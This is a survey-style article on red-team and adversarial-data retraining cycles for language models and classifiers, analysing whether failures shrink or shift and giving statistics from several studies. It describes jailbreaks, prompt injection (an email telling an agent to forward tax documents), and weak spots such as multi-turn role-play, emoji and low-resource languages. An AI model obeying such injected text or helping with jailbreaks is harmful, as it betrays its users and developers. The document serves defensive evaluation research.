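# Retraining AI models on failures that people find: whether failures disappear or move elsewhere

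## The cycle of attack and retraining, and what it could achieve

To improve an AI model, many developers ask people to write inputs that make it fail, retrain it on the inputs that do, and then have people attack the retrained model. Each pass through this cycle is called a round. Researchers who study language tasks call the first step, collecting the inputs, adversarial data collection. In companies, the attackers usually form a "red team", and Microsoft calls the whole process a "break-fix" cycle. The early studies used crowdworkers and small text classifiers. Companies now train chatbots this way, as well as agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf, for example by reading email or browsing the web.

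Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, presented a website where people try to fool language models, and hoped for a "virtuous cycle" in which the failures people find become training data for stronger models. But a model might learn little beyond the particular attacks in its training data. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), who describe recent work at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*, start from this concern. They say that collections of attacks are limited in size, so models quickly overfit to the patterns in them and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. If nothing else happened, retraining would mostly move failures to inputs that nobody has tried yet.

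### One round, step by step

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran the cycle for 20 rounds on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Each round took about a day.

The cycle began with the attackers, who were paid crowdworkers. A worker received a paragraph and wrote ten statements about it, some that followed from the paragraph and some that did not. The worker saw the model's answer after each statement, and so could learn where the model was weak. Attackers in other studies get similar feedback. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), writers saw the probability that the model assigned to each possible answer, and kept trying until they fooled it or ran out of tries (five in the first round, ten in later rounds). Someone who revises their attempts based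 on the model's responses is called an adaptive attacker.

Next, at least three other workers labelled each statement without seeing the writer's label, because when a writer and a model disagree, the writer may be the one who is wrong. If the workers disagreed, two more labelled the statement, and it passed only if four of the five agreed. Writers earned a bonus for fooling the model only if their statement passed. Of 11,000 statements that people wrote against the successive retrained models, 6,911 passed. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) did not include this step and relied on each writer's own judgement that a message was offensive.

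The researchers then trained the model further on everything they had collected, from earlier rounds as well as the latest, and had the attackers try again. Dinan and colleagues also included their original training data, over 100,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) added ordinary tasks such as writing and tool use, so that the model would keep its other skills while learning to resist attacks.

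Companies follow the same outline with more stages. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft prepared safety data, trained its Phi-3 models on it, picked promising versions with automatic tests, and passed these to a red team that worked independently of the trainers. The weaknesses the red team reported then shaped the next batch of data. More recently, the attackers have often been models too. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for ways to hijack the company's browser agent. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed, then releases those versions to users. Because the attacker runs continuously, the rounds of attack and retraining become less distinct.

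### The tasks

What counts as a failure depends on the task, and five tasks supply most of the evidence.

In natural language inference, a model decides whether a statement is definitely correct given a passage (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction), or neither (neutral). Wallace, Williams and colleagues merged contradiction and neutral into one category. One passage in Nie and colleagues' data explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. A writer wrote that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model wrongly accepted the statement.

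In the form of question answering discussed here, a model must pick out the words in a passage that answer a question. In offensive-language detection, a model sorts messages into safe and offensive. Dinan and colleagues counted a message as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. Whether a message is offensive can depend on context. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own, but offensive as a reply to someone who has asked whether to hurt themselves.

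The other two tasks concern chatbots and agents. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with the kind of request it was trained to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. A model could resist every jailbreak by refusing everything, so testers usually count refusals of harmless requests too. Microsoft's tests of Phi-3 included 250 harmless prompts for this purpose.

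A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads, meant to override what its user or developer asked for. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize unread email. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger, and an agent that obeys has failed. Guo and colleagues place both kinds of attack in one scheme, an order of authority among instructions. The company that provides the model ranks highest, then the developer of the application, then the user, and last the text that comes back from tools such as a web search. An attack succeeds when lower-ranking text overrides a higher-ranking instruction. (Some researchers, including the GPT-Red team, also speak of "direct" prompt injection when a user's own message tries to override the developer.)

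### From programming contests to language models

Dinan and colleagues trace their method to a contest in secure programming. Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019) held three such contests in 2015 and 2016 and report on them in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*. Teams first built software to a specification, for example a pair of programs that act as a bank and a cash machine. Other teams then read the code and submitted test cases that exposed defects. For ordinary bugs, the organizers' software also ran each test on a reference program, and counted the test only if the reference program passed it and the team's program failed. Finally, the builders repaired their programs.

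The rules for repairs had to settle how to count separate defects, a problem that returns in every later version of the idea. If one fix cured several failing tests, the organizers counted those tests as a single defect. The first contest drew more than 20,000 test cases and only a few hundred fixes, so the number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how many separate things are wrong. The important unit is the repair region, the set of failures that one repair removes. A judge can read a fix to a program and decide whether it corrects one flaw, but retraining changes a very large number of numerical weights at once, and nobody can tell by reading them which other failures have gone.

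*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) applied the contest to language. "Breakers" slightly changed sentences from film reviews, hoping that a system would get one version right and the other wrong. For example, "I love this movie!" became "I'm mad for this movie!", which a crude system might classify as angry. The organizers argued that systems trained on ordinary text learn to neglect whatever is rare in it, and that ordinary test data does not reveal this because it has the same gaps. Their contest had no phase for fixing the systems. Dinan and colleagues restored that phase in 2019 and repeated the cycle of breaking and fixing, and Nie and colleagues did the same for natural language inference that year.

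### Failures in testing and failures in use

The failure set after round $t$, written $V_t$, contains all inputs on which the model then fails, whether or not anyone has found them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) uses the same symbol for the attacks that still work after a series of repairs. A chatbot may answer the same input differently each time, so membership in $V_t$ needs a threshold, such as a harmful answer on more than a fixed share of tries.

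Let $p$ be the distribution of inputs in ordinary use, and $q_t$ the distribution of attackers' attempts on the model after round $t$. The fooling rate is $q_t(V_t)$, the probability that an attacker's attempt lands in the failure set. The failure rate in use is $p(V_t)$, the probability that an ordinary input does. Worst-case reliability, which is how well a model holds up on the inputs most likely to break it, is a separate quantity. Retraining can change both rates because it changes $V_t$, and attackers can change the fooling rate by changing $q_t$.

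The two rates can differ greatly. For *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find web pages that a hate-speech classifier got wrong. Hate speech makes up less than 0.1% of web pages, so by their illustrative arithmetic someone would need to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that a fairly accurate classifier had missed. By contrast, 27% of the pages that the paid challengers submitted exposed an error. Pay also affected which errors people looked for. In an early version of the task, challengers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. The researchers had to split the task in two to get the errors they wanted.

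An invented example shows how a fooling rate can depend on where attackers look. Suppose that all of a model's failures lie in two separate regions of the input space. Ordinary users meet a failure from region A once in 1,000 uses, and one from region B once in 100,000. Attackers succeed on 20% of their attempts in any region that the developers have not repaired. At first they all work in A, so the fooling rate is 20%. The developers then repair A completely. The fooling rate is now 0% if the attackers stay in A, but still 20% if they move to B. The model is the same in both cases, and its failure rate in ordinary use has fallen about a hundredfold.

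| Situation | Fooling rate | Failures per 100,000 ordinary uses |
|---|---|---|
| No repair, attackers in A | 20% | 101 |
| A repaired, attackers stay in A | 0% | 1 |
| A repaired, attackers move to B | 20% | 1 |
| B repaired instead, attackers only in B | 0% | 100 |

The last row shows that if the attackers had started in B and stayed there, repairing B would have cut the fooling rate from 20% to 0%, while ordinary users would have noticed almost no difference. The fooling rate can also stay flat while the model improves a lot.

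A little algebra separates the two influences. The change in the fooling rate from one round to the next is

$$q_{t+1}(V_{t+1}) - q_t(V_t) = \big[q_t(V_{t+1}) - q_t(V_t)\big] + \big[q_{t+1}(V_{t+1}) - q_t(V_{t+1})\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the repair on the old mix of attacks. The second is the effect of attackers changing their mix of attacks, with the new model held fixed. In the example, the first is minus 20 percentage points, and the second is either zero or plus 20.

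Developers can easily check whether retraining fixed known failures by replaying old attacks on the new model, and published results often measure only that. Microsoft ran a set of its red team's prompts on the Phi-3 models before and after several rounds of attack and retraining, and harmful responses fell by 75% on average. This is good evidence that retraining worked against the kinds of attack the red team had used, but the test didn't cover the attacks a red team would try next. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* also points out that the red team wrote the prompts to elicit harm, so the percentages of harmful responses are higher than they would be in ordinary use.

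The second bracket is harder to determine because $q_t$ can shift even when the attackers do not change. Guo and colleagues never retrained their attacker model, but its attacks still became harder over time because it tested each draft on an improving defender and revised the draft accordingly. Nie and colleagues treat a falling error rate as a sign of a better model only on the assumption that the quality of the writers and the difficulty of the passages stay constant. This inference also requires the writers to keep looking in the same places, but a bonus for every success gives them good reason to look elsewhere.

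### What a round can do to the failure set

Four outcomes are possible, and the fooling rate alone does not tell them apart.

1. The failure set shrinks, and attackers who search as widely and as skilfully as before find less. Their discovery effort, the attempts or hours or money they spend per failure, goes up.
2. The failure set shrinks, but the search moves on to failures that were there all along. This is the move from A to B, and the fooling rate may not fall at all.
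3. Retraining creates new failures, so that $V_{t+1}$ contains inputs that the previous model handled correctly.
4. Old failures return. An input that left the failure set after one round is back in it after a later one.

People often describe both the second and third outcomes by saying that the developers fixed one thing and something else broke. Both are failure migration, in that people now find failures in a different part of the input space, but they have opposite implications for whether the repair was worth making. Developers can tell them apart by running each newly found failure on the model from before the repair. If the old model fails too, the failure was already there, and if it doesn't, the failure appeared with retraining.

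Even then, the effect on reliability depends on how common the new failures are. Suppose that repairing A also creates a region C, which ordinary users meet once in 10,000 uses. The failure rate in use falls from 101 to 11 per 100,000, making the model about nine times more reliable, although attackers who find C will be right to report that retraining broke something. If users met C once in 500 uses, the same repair would have made the model less reliable.

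Checking whether old failures have returned requires a different test. Majumdar and Chavan distinguish three things a defender needs: a search that keeps reaching unrepaired failures, repairs that work, and later updates that preserve those repairs. The third, called retention, is not automatic, because further training can weaken protection that a model already had. Keeping a list of past failures is not enough, because, as Majumdar and Chavan note, a system can start failing a test again while that test sits in a database. Someone therefore has to rerun the whole list after every update.

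## How often people fooled the model in successive rounds

Three studies from 2019 and 2020 measured how often people fooled a text classifier over several rounds. Dinan and colleagues ran three rounds on single offensive messages, then a fourth in which attackers wrote replies within a conversation. Nie and colleagues ran three rounds on natural language inference. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) covered four rounds on hate speech. In each study, the fooling rate fell most after the first retraining. It then levelled off well above zero for inference and hate speech. For offensive messages, it was still falling in round 3 but rose again in round 4, when attackers could use the earlier conversation.

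| Study and measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues: mean score out of 5 | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 | 2.89 (conversation) |
| Dinan and colleagues: messages that fooled the classifiers | 74.3% | 31.1% | 18.3% | 76.8% (doubtful) |
| Nie and colleagues: confirmed errors | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | – |
| Nie and colleagues: confirmed errors, Wikipedia passages only | 18.33% | 8.07% | 6.92% | – |
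| Vidgen and colleagues: entries that fooled the model | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |

The levels in different rows are not comparable because the studies counted errors differently. For example, Nie and colleagues counted an error only if at least two other people agreed with the writer, while Dinan and colleagues relied on the writer's judgment alone.

In Dinan and colleagues' study, workers played for points that did not affect their pay. A worker could win up to five points in a session, with two tries at each. A message scored only if the original classifier and the latest retrained one both marked it as safe. The scores and the per-message rates agree for the first three rounds. If each message succeeds with probability $p$, the expected score is $5\,(1-(1-p)^2)$, which comes to 4.67, 2.63 and 1.66 for the reported rates. For the conversation round, though, the reported rate of 76.8%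 would give a score of about 4.7, while the reported score is 2.89, which fits a rate of about 35%. One of the two figures is probably wrong, but both are well above the values for round 3.

Vidgen and colleagues hired and trained 20 annotators, who worked over four months. The researchers trained their first model on 11 existing datasets totaling about 469,000 entries, and each round added roughly 10,000 more. The annotators' instructions changed each round. In round 1 they used their own ideas, in round 2 they targeted a list of known weaknesses, in round 3 they adapted hateful material they had found online, and in round 4 each of them concentrated on hate against one group. From round 2 on, half the entries were copies of other entries, edited just enough to reverse the correct answer.

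### How much of the fall came from retraining

Dinan and colleagues ran every message through both the original classifier and the retrained one, so their records can be used to check whether the attackers changed. A frozen-model control is an unchanged model that people attack alongside the retrained one.

The original classifier passed 74.3% of the attackers' messages as safe in round 1, 75.8% in round 2 and 83.2% in round 3, so the attackers, if anything, became slightly better at fooling it. Of the messages that the original classifier missed, the retrained classifiers caught 59% in round 2 and 78% in round 3. This comparison is imperfect, because attackers had to fool both classifiers to score and so had a reason to abandon messages that the original one could catch. Still, it is good evidence that retraining caused most of the fall in the attackers' success rate.

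The drop between Nie and colleagues' first two rounds is harder to attribute to retraining, because they also replaced the underlying model, BERT, with a stronger one, RoBERTa, and added a large fact-checking dataset. Their results on held-out failures from round 1, all of which BERT had got wrong, give a rough idea of how much each change contributed. RoBERTa got 47.6% of them right when trained on the same ordinary data as BERT. Adding the fact-checking data raised this to 54.0%, and adding the examples that people had written in round 1 raised it to 68.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the model had seen any adversarial data, although guessing among the three answers would already get a third of them right.

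Nie and colleagues also recorded how much work each confirmed error took.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3, all texts | Round 3, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent errors, before checking | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
| Confirmed errors | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Tries, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) | 7.4 (5) |
| Seconds per confirmed error, mean (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) | 337 (190) |

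The mean number of tries to fool the model nearly doubled from round 1 to round 2, but part of that increase came from a higher limit on tries. Writers could make five tries per passage in round 1 and ten in later rounds, so the round 1 mean could not have exceeded five. The higher limit also allows more failed tries on difficult passages, which can lower the model's error rate even if the model has not improved.

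The cleanest comparison is between round 2 and the Wikipedia part of round 3, which used the same type of model, limit on tries and source of passages. The main difference was that the round-3 model had trained on the roughly 45,000 examples from round 2. Pay also rose, to encourage writers as the task got harder. The confirmed error rate fell from 8.07% to 6.92%, a reduction of about a seventh. Writers needed one more try on average, but about the same amount of time. The improvement was far smaller than the one between the first two rounds.

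When other workers checked the apparent errors, they did not confirm 38% of them in round 1 and about half in later rounds. As a model improves, a larger share of its disagreements with writers come from the writers' own mistakes. A study that skipped this check would find a higher plateau because it would count some of those mistakes as model failures.

The fall in Vidgen and colleagues' study may understate the model's improvement, because the annotators became more skilled and had better guidance as the rounds went on, which would have pushed the rate up. But it may also overstate the improvement, because the rounds after the first included edited copies that annotators wrote without seeing the model's answers, so they couldn't adapt them to its weaknesses.

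### Test sets made only of failures

Researchers usually set aside part of each round's data as a test set, and a model can score very low on it even when most attempts to fool that model failed. In Nie and colleagues' study, fewer than one in ten attempts to fool the round 3 model produced a confirmed error, but the same type of model answered only 20.4% of that round's test set correctly, which is worse than guessing.

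The explanation is a selection effect. Nie and colleagues built each test set only from confirmed errors of the model under attack. In the notation introduced earlier, attempts in round $t$ come from the distribution $q_t$, and $V_t$ is the failure set of the model under attack. The test set is a sample from $q_t$ restricted to $V_t$. For any model $g$ with failure set $V_g$, the expected accuracy on it is

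$$1-\frac{q_t(V_t\cap V_g)}{q_t(V_t)}.$$

If $g$ is the attacked model itself, the fraction equals 1 and the accuracy is zero, whether the model failed on half of all attempts or on one in a million. Low accuracy on such a test set therefore doesn't mean that the model fails often. For a different model, accuracy measures the share of the attacked model's failures that the different model avoids.

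BERT scored zero on the round-1 test set for this reason. In rounds 2 and 3, Nie and colleagues attacked an ensemble of models that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and each attempt went to one member at random. An input that fools one member does not always fool the others, so the scores were about 20% instead of zero.

Comparing models on these sets can also be misleading. The BERT model from round 1, which had never trained on adversarial data, scored 28.8% on the round-3 test set, while the much stronger RoBERTa model scored 20.4%. The round-3 writers had been looking for RoBERTa's failures, not BERT's, so RoBERTa's lower score doesn't show that two rounds of retraining and a better underlying model made things worse.

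The same effect explains the zeros in Dinan and colleagues' results. The table gives F1 scores for offensive messages. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of offensive messages that a classifier catches and the share of its warnings that are correct. It is zero if the classifier catches no offensive messages and 100 if it makes no mistakes.

| Classifier trained on | Round-1 test | Round-2 test | Round-3 test |
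|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original data and round 1 | 71.8 | 0 | 32.1 |
| Original data and rounds 1–2 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0 |
| Original data and rounds 1–3 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |

Every zero in the table results from how the researchers selected messages. They kept an offensive message only if it had fooled both the original classifier and the latest one, so neither could catch any of that round's offensive messages. The other cells are informative, but each is based on only 100 offensive messages, mixed with 900 safe ones.

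The round-1 classifier had an F1 score of 32.1 on the round-3 test and caught 22 of the 100 offensive messages. The classifier trained on all three rounds scored 59.9 and caught 50. Training on the latest attacks therefore helped a lot with new messages of the same sort, but the classifier still missed half of them. Earlier improvements mostly lasted. On the round-1 test, the final classifier caught 86 of the 100 offensive messages, compared with 81 for the previous classifier, and its F1 score was slightly lower only because it raised more false alarms.

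The 22 messages that the round-1 classifier caught had all fooled its successor. Some of this would happen even if the second retraining had done no damage, since any two classifiers make somewhat different mistakes and the researchers had selected messages that one of them got wrong. The members of Nie and colleagues' ensemble were trained on the same data, yet they too disagreed on many of the selected failures.

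*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024), a later study of German hate speech, gives a more extreme example. The researchers ran their classifier on a million newspaper sentences, where they expected almost no hate speech, and it flagged 8,056. Annotators checked 3,227 of these, starting with the ones to which the classifier gave the highest confidence, and found nearly all of them harmless. Because the researchers kept only flagged sentences, the fooling rate for this part of the data is close to 100%. Across all the newspaper sentences, the false alarm rate was at most 0.8%.

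Keeping the unsuccessful attempts avoids this problem, because the attacked model's score is no longer forced to zero. Vidgen and colleagues included both successful and unsuccessful attempts in their test sets. The model attacked in round 4 scored 76.0 on that round's test set and 92.0 on the one from round 1 (F1 scores averaged over hateful and harmless entries), which suggests that the later entries were harder.

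### Where the fall stopped

In Vidgen and colleagues' study, the fooling rate was 27.8% in round 3 and 27.7% in round 4, but it varied widely between kinds of hate. Threats fooled the model about 18% of the time in each of the last three rounds. Animosity, meaning implicit or subtle abuse, fooled it 40.1%, 53.8% and 44.5% of the time in those rounds. Entries that praised or justified hateful people, groups or events fooled it 53.8%, 59.6% and 49.2% of the time, although the whole dataset contained only 207 of them.

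For every kind of hate, the rate in round 4 was within five percentage points of the rate in round 2, but the overall rate fell from 34.3% to 27.7%. Most of that fall must therefore have come from the model wrongly flagging harmless entries less often. Two more rounds of retraining did little to reduce the share of hateful entries that got past the model, at least against annotators who were also improving.

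Over the same four rounds, accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. HateCheck is a separate, fixed test of 3,728 short entries that cover 29 things a hate-speech classifier should be able to handle. The best of four other classifiers that researchers had tried on it got 77%. Part of the gain may come from the list of weaknesses that annotators received in round 2, which resembled the weaknesses HateCheck tests for. Vidgen and colleagues found 21 entries in their data that matched HateCheck entries almost exactly, too few for direct copying to explain much of the gain.

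So a model that failed on 5% of a fixed test still failed on more than a quarter of what people wrote to fool it. Both results can hold because a fixed test covers weaknesses its designers already knew about, while attackers who see the model's answers can keep working on whatever still fools it. Vidgen and colleagues point out that a good HateCheck score only shows that particular weaknesses are absent.

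Goldzycher and colleagues' German study also levelled off, though with much less data. People fooled the classifier with 41.3% of their entries in round 1. For entries they wrote themselves, the rate was 34.5% in round 2 and 31.3% in round 4, but these figures rest on only 138 and 160 entries, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In round 4 the annotators also edited difficult examples from earlier rounds to reverse the correct answer. These edited versions fooled the classifier 37.8% of the time, so the way people searched for failures made at least as much difference as another round of retraining.

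Three or four rounds are too few to tell where any of these rates would have settled. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran a twenty-round experiment, discussed later.

### Rounds of attack on chatbots

Round-by-round figures for human attacks on chatbots are scarcer, and the most useful come from Meta. For *Llama 2* (2023), experts attacked each new version of the model over several months, and the developers used the results in further safety training. They measured how many successful attack prompts one person wrote per hour. For the smallest model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45, so the time a tester needed per success rose from about 33 minutes to about two and a quarter hours.

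The developers also replayed earlier attacks, and on average each new version resisted 90% of the prompts that had broken previous ones. The hourly rate is the better guide to failures that nobody had found yet, but it also depends on the testers' skill and what they chose to try. The developers did not have testers keep attacking an unchanged model for comparison, so those influences can't be separated from changes in the model.

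Meta's later report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes a similar process in which Meta used red-team findings to inform its safety training data. Several kinds of attack still worked on successive versions of the model, particularly in combination. One reported weakness was harmful answers in languages with little safety training data.

Two other projects report similar numbers, but neither measures how often people fooled the model in successive rounds. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds of training. These results come from an evaluation set, so they are closer to the HateCheck result than to a fresh search by attackers. For *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), people held 14,576 conversations in which they tried to make a chatbot break specific rules. They succeeded in 41% of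 rated cases for a rule against claiming to have feelings and 16% for a rule against giving financial advice. The researchers pooled conversations with many versions of the chatbot, so these rates do not show a trend.

In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), people asked questions about an image until they fooled the model answering them. This was a single collection, with no retraining between rounds.

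Some of the newest projects run the rounds without human attackers. In *Safin-1.5* (2026), automated methods attack the current model, and the developers use the successful attacks to choose and train the next version. *ReSI* (2026) gives the training recipes for two families of models, and in both, the program that generated the attacks changed between rounds. Changing the program also changes $q_t$, so even a full series of success rates would mix the effect of retraining with the effect of a new attacker.

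### When a new kind of input opens

The clearest rebound comes from a continuation of Vidgen and colleagues' work. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) started with a model trained on all four earlier rounds of text and asked ten annotators to fool it with entries that contained emoji, over three weekly rounds. Counting only original entries and not edited copies, the fooling rate rose by 35 percentage points to over 60%, which was higher than in the first round of the text study. It fell by 24 points after one retraining and by only one more point after a second, which left it above 35%.

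On a separate test, the model recognized about 99% of a set of hateful statements when they named the target group in words, but 33% when an emoji stood for the group. The model had seen few emoji in training, and earlier attackers had not concentrated on them, so the low fooling rate in round 4 did not reveal this weakness.

Retraining on only about 2,000 new examples raised the model's F1 score on the emoji test sets from 0.49 to 0.77, while its score on the earlier text barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. Two further rounds brought no more improvement on the emoji sets. Failures fell and then levelled off, as before, but on a smaller scale and within one kind of input.

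Conversation had a similar effect in Dinan and colleagues' study. The classifier that people attacked in the fourth round had learned to judge only single messages. Attackers could now use replies that were insulting only in context, such as telling someone who loves to read that reading the menu doesn't count. Their messages also got shorter, because the conversation supplied some of the meaning. When the researchers trained a classifier on these attacks, it scored 66.4 with the conversation included in its input and 59.0 without it. More examples alone would not have fixed all of the single-message classifier's failures, because its input lacked some of the information needed to recognize these attacks.

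Nie and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their third round, when they added news, fiction, speech transcripts and instructions to the Wikipedia passages. Compared with round 2, the confirmed error rate fell on Wikipedia but rose slightly across all texts, to 8.60%.

The change of texts also makes it harder to tell which failures retraining repaired. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, sorted 3,200 of the confirmed errors by the reasoning they required. Reasoning about numbers played a part in 40.8% of errors in round 1, 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3. The drop came from adding texts with fewer numbers in them, rather than from a repair that pushed attackers towards other weaknesses. Across all rounds, numbers were involved in 39.7% of errors on Wikipedia passages, 17.2% on news and 3.5% on fiction. The first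 two rounds used only Wikipedia, so the share among the Wikipedia errors in round 3 must also have been about 40%.

Chatbots have shown the same unevenness between kinds of input. After the work on Phi-3, Microsoft's red team tested a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, in four languages. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* reports that in all four, the model usually refused direct requests for harmful content and resisted well-known jailbreaks, but produced harmful content when testers used role-play over several turns. Microsoft had already included conversations in its attacks on the earlier models, so the weakness had persisted despite that work, or at least the earlier repairs had not fully covered it.

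Dinan and colleagues recorded which messages fooled the retrained classifier but not the original, which helps to show whether retraining had created the failures behind the rebound. Such messages made up 0.6% of attempts in round 2, 0.8% in round 3 and 1.4% in the conversation round. Nearly all the failures that people found in conversation were therefore failures of the original classifier too. However, workers scored only when they fooled both classifiers, so they had no reason to look for failures that retraining had introduced.

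## Attackers who learn and groups of attackers that change

A fooling rate depends on the attackers as well as the model, just as an exam mark depends on both the student and the questions. Researchers who study exams often use the Rasch model, which appears in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey of related methods. In it, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. The same equation can describe attacks. If attacker $i$ has skill $s_i$ and model $m$ has resistance $r_m$, the probability $P_{im}$ that an attempt succeeds satisfies

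$$\log\frac{P_{im}}{1-P_{im}} = s_i - r_m.$$

If the attackers' skill and the model's resistance rise by the same amount, every probability of fooling the model stays the same. A flat fooling rate could therefore mean that neither side improved, or that both did. Changes in how a study collects attacks can also change the rate. The table gives the usual direction of each effect.

| Change between rounds | Fooling rate | Retraining then looks |
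|---|---|---|
| Attackers gain skill or get better guidance | rises | less effective than it was |
| Pay for each success goes up | rises | less effective |
| Source texts become less familiar to the model | rises | less effective |
| Unsuccessful attackers leave | rises | less effective |
| Attackers reuse a trick that still works | rises | less effective |
| Attackers get more tries at each passage | falls | more effective than it was |
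| Developers switch to a stronger underlying model | falls | more effective |
| Skilled attackers leave | falls | more effective |
| Tired attackers repeat what no longer works | falls | more effective |
| The model has trained on the same people's writing | falls | more effective than it would against new people |

### Skill, guidance and working conditions

Vidgen and colleagues report that their hate-speech annotators "became more experienced and skilled" and wrote harder entries as the months went on. In discussion sessions, the annotators described adjusting their writing in response to the model's answers. Their guidance in round 2 gave examples of 22 kinds of difficult content, ten hateful and twelve harmless.

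Nobody kept attacking the first model for comparison, but the researchers ran it on the later test sets. Its average F1 score was 44.8 on entries from round 1, then 54.4, 66.1 and 60.9 on entries from rounds 2 to 4. If the annotators had only become better at fooling models in general, these scores should have fallen. They probably rose because the annotators were now looking for weaknesses in the first model's successors, though the edited copies in the later rounds may also have contributed. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat replaying new attacks on an old model as a frozen-model control, which requires people to be trying to fool the old model. Dinan and colleagues' study met this requirement by counting a message as a success only if it fooled both the original classifier and the latest one.

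In Nie and colleagues' study, writers' pay, the number of tries allowed, the source texts and the underlying model all changed between rounds. From round 2 on, writers also faced a random member of an ensemble, so a writer who found a weak spot in one member might face a different member on the next try. This would probably have lowered the fooling rate even without retraining. The changes pushed the rate in different directions by unknown amounts, so there is no simple way to correct for them.

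An attack success rate also depends on what researchers count as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Participants could see a model's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Their 8,648 successes make up 3.2% of 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of 67,634 submissions. If participants became choosier about what they submitted, the success rate per submission would rise even if the models and the attacks stayed the same.

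### Differences between attackers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic project in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies from chatbots. About 50 of the workers made about 80% of the attempts. The researchers also estimated how effective each worker was, based on the worst reply in each conversation as rated by a separate scoring model, and found that some workers were particularly effective.

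Such uneven activity makes a fooling rate less certain than it would be if all the attackers were equally active. If $w_i$ is the share of attempts that attacker $i$ makes, and differences between attackers are the main source of uncertainty, the rate is about as certain as one measured with $1/\sum w_i^2$ equally active people. When 50 people make 80% of the attempts, that number is at most about 77, however evenly the remaining attempts are spread. The rate can therefore change noticeably when a few busy attackers join or leave.

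Success has been just as uneven in other groups of attackers. In a security contest that *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) analyses, about a third of players solved every challenge, while many solved very few. Dziemian and colleagues say that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results.

The fooling rate can fall sharply when the mix of attackers changes, even if the model doesn't. Suppose that skilled attackers succeed on 40% of attempts and unskilled attackers on 5%. If skilled attackers make half the attempts, the fooling rate is 22.5%. If they lose interest and make only a tenth of them, it falls to 8.5%. A developer who retrained the model between those two rounds could easily attribute the whole fall to retraining. Changes in who takes part are common in practice. Wallace and colleagues kept one model frozen throughout their 20 rounds of natural language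 inference and attributed the fluctuations in its fooling rate to differences between workers.

Attackers' success rates do not always rise or fall over time. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, which had no retraining step, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants may have gained little skill over the two weeks of the main competition, or new scenarios and less skilled participants may have offset their gains.

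Attackers can also differ in what they call a success. Ganguli and colleagues asked workers to rate their own attempts, then had three other people rate a sample of 1,000 conversations. Agreement was poor to fair. For a simple yes or no, it was 0.49 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In a study that relies on self-ratings, the fooling rate could change because newer attackers have a stricter or looser idea of harm.

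### Repetition

Repetition can push the fooling rate up or down. In Vidgen and colleagues' second round, some annotators wrote many entries with the same sentence structure, changing little except the group mentioned, partly to cover more groups and partly to get as many errors as possible from a weakness they had found. While a template like this works, it raises the fooling rate but reveals little that is new. After retraining, the model handles all the template's entries easily, so the rate drops by more than the variety of repaired failures justifies. The researchers banned templates after that round.

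Ganguli and colleagues also saw workers reuse templates, which they attribute to how the workers were paid. Most earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, so they could earn more by working quickly. This kind of pay gives people less reason to care whether a template still works, so repetition is more likely to lower the fooling rate.

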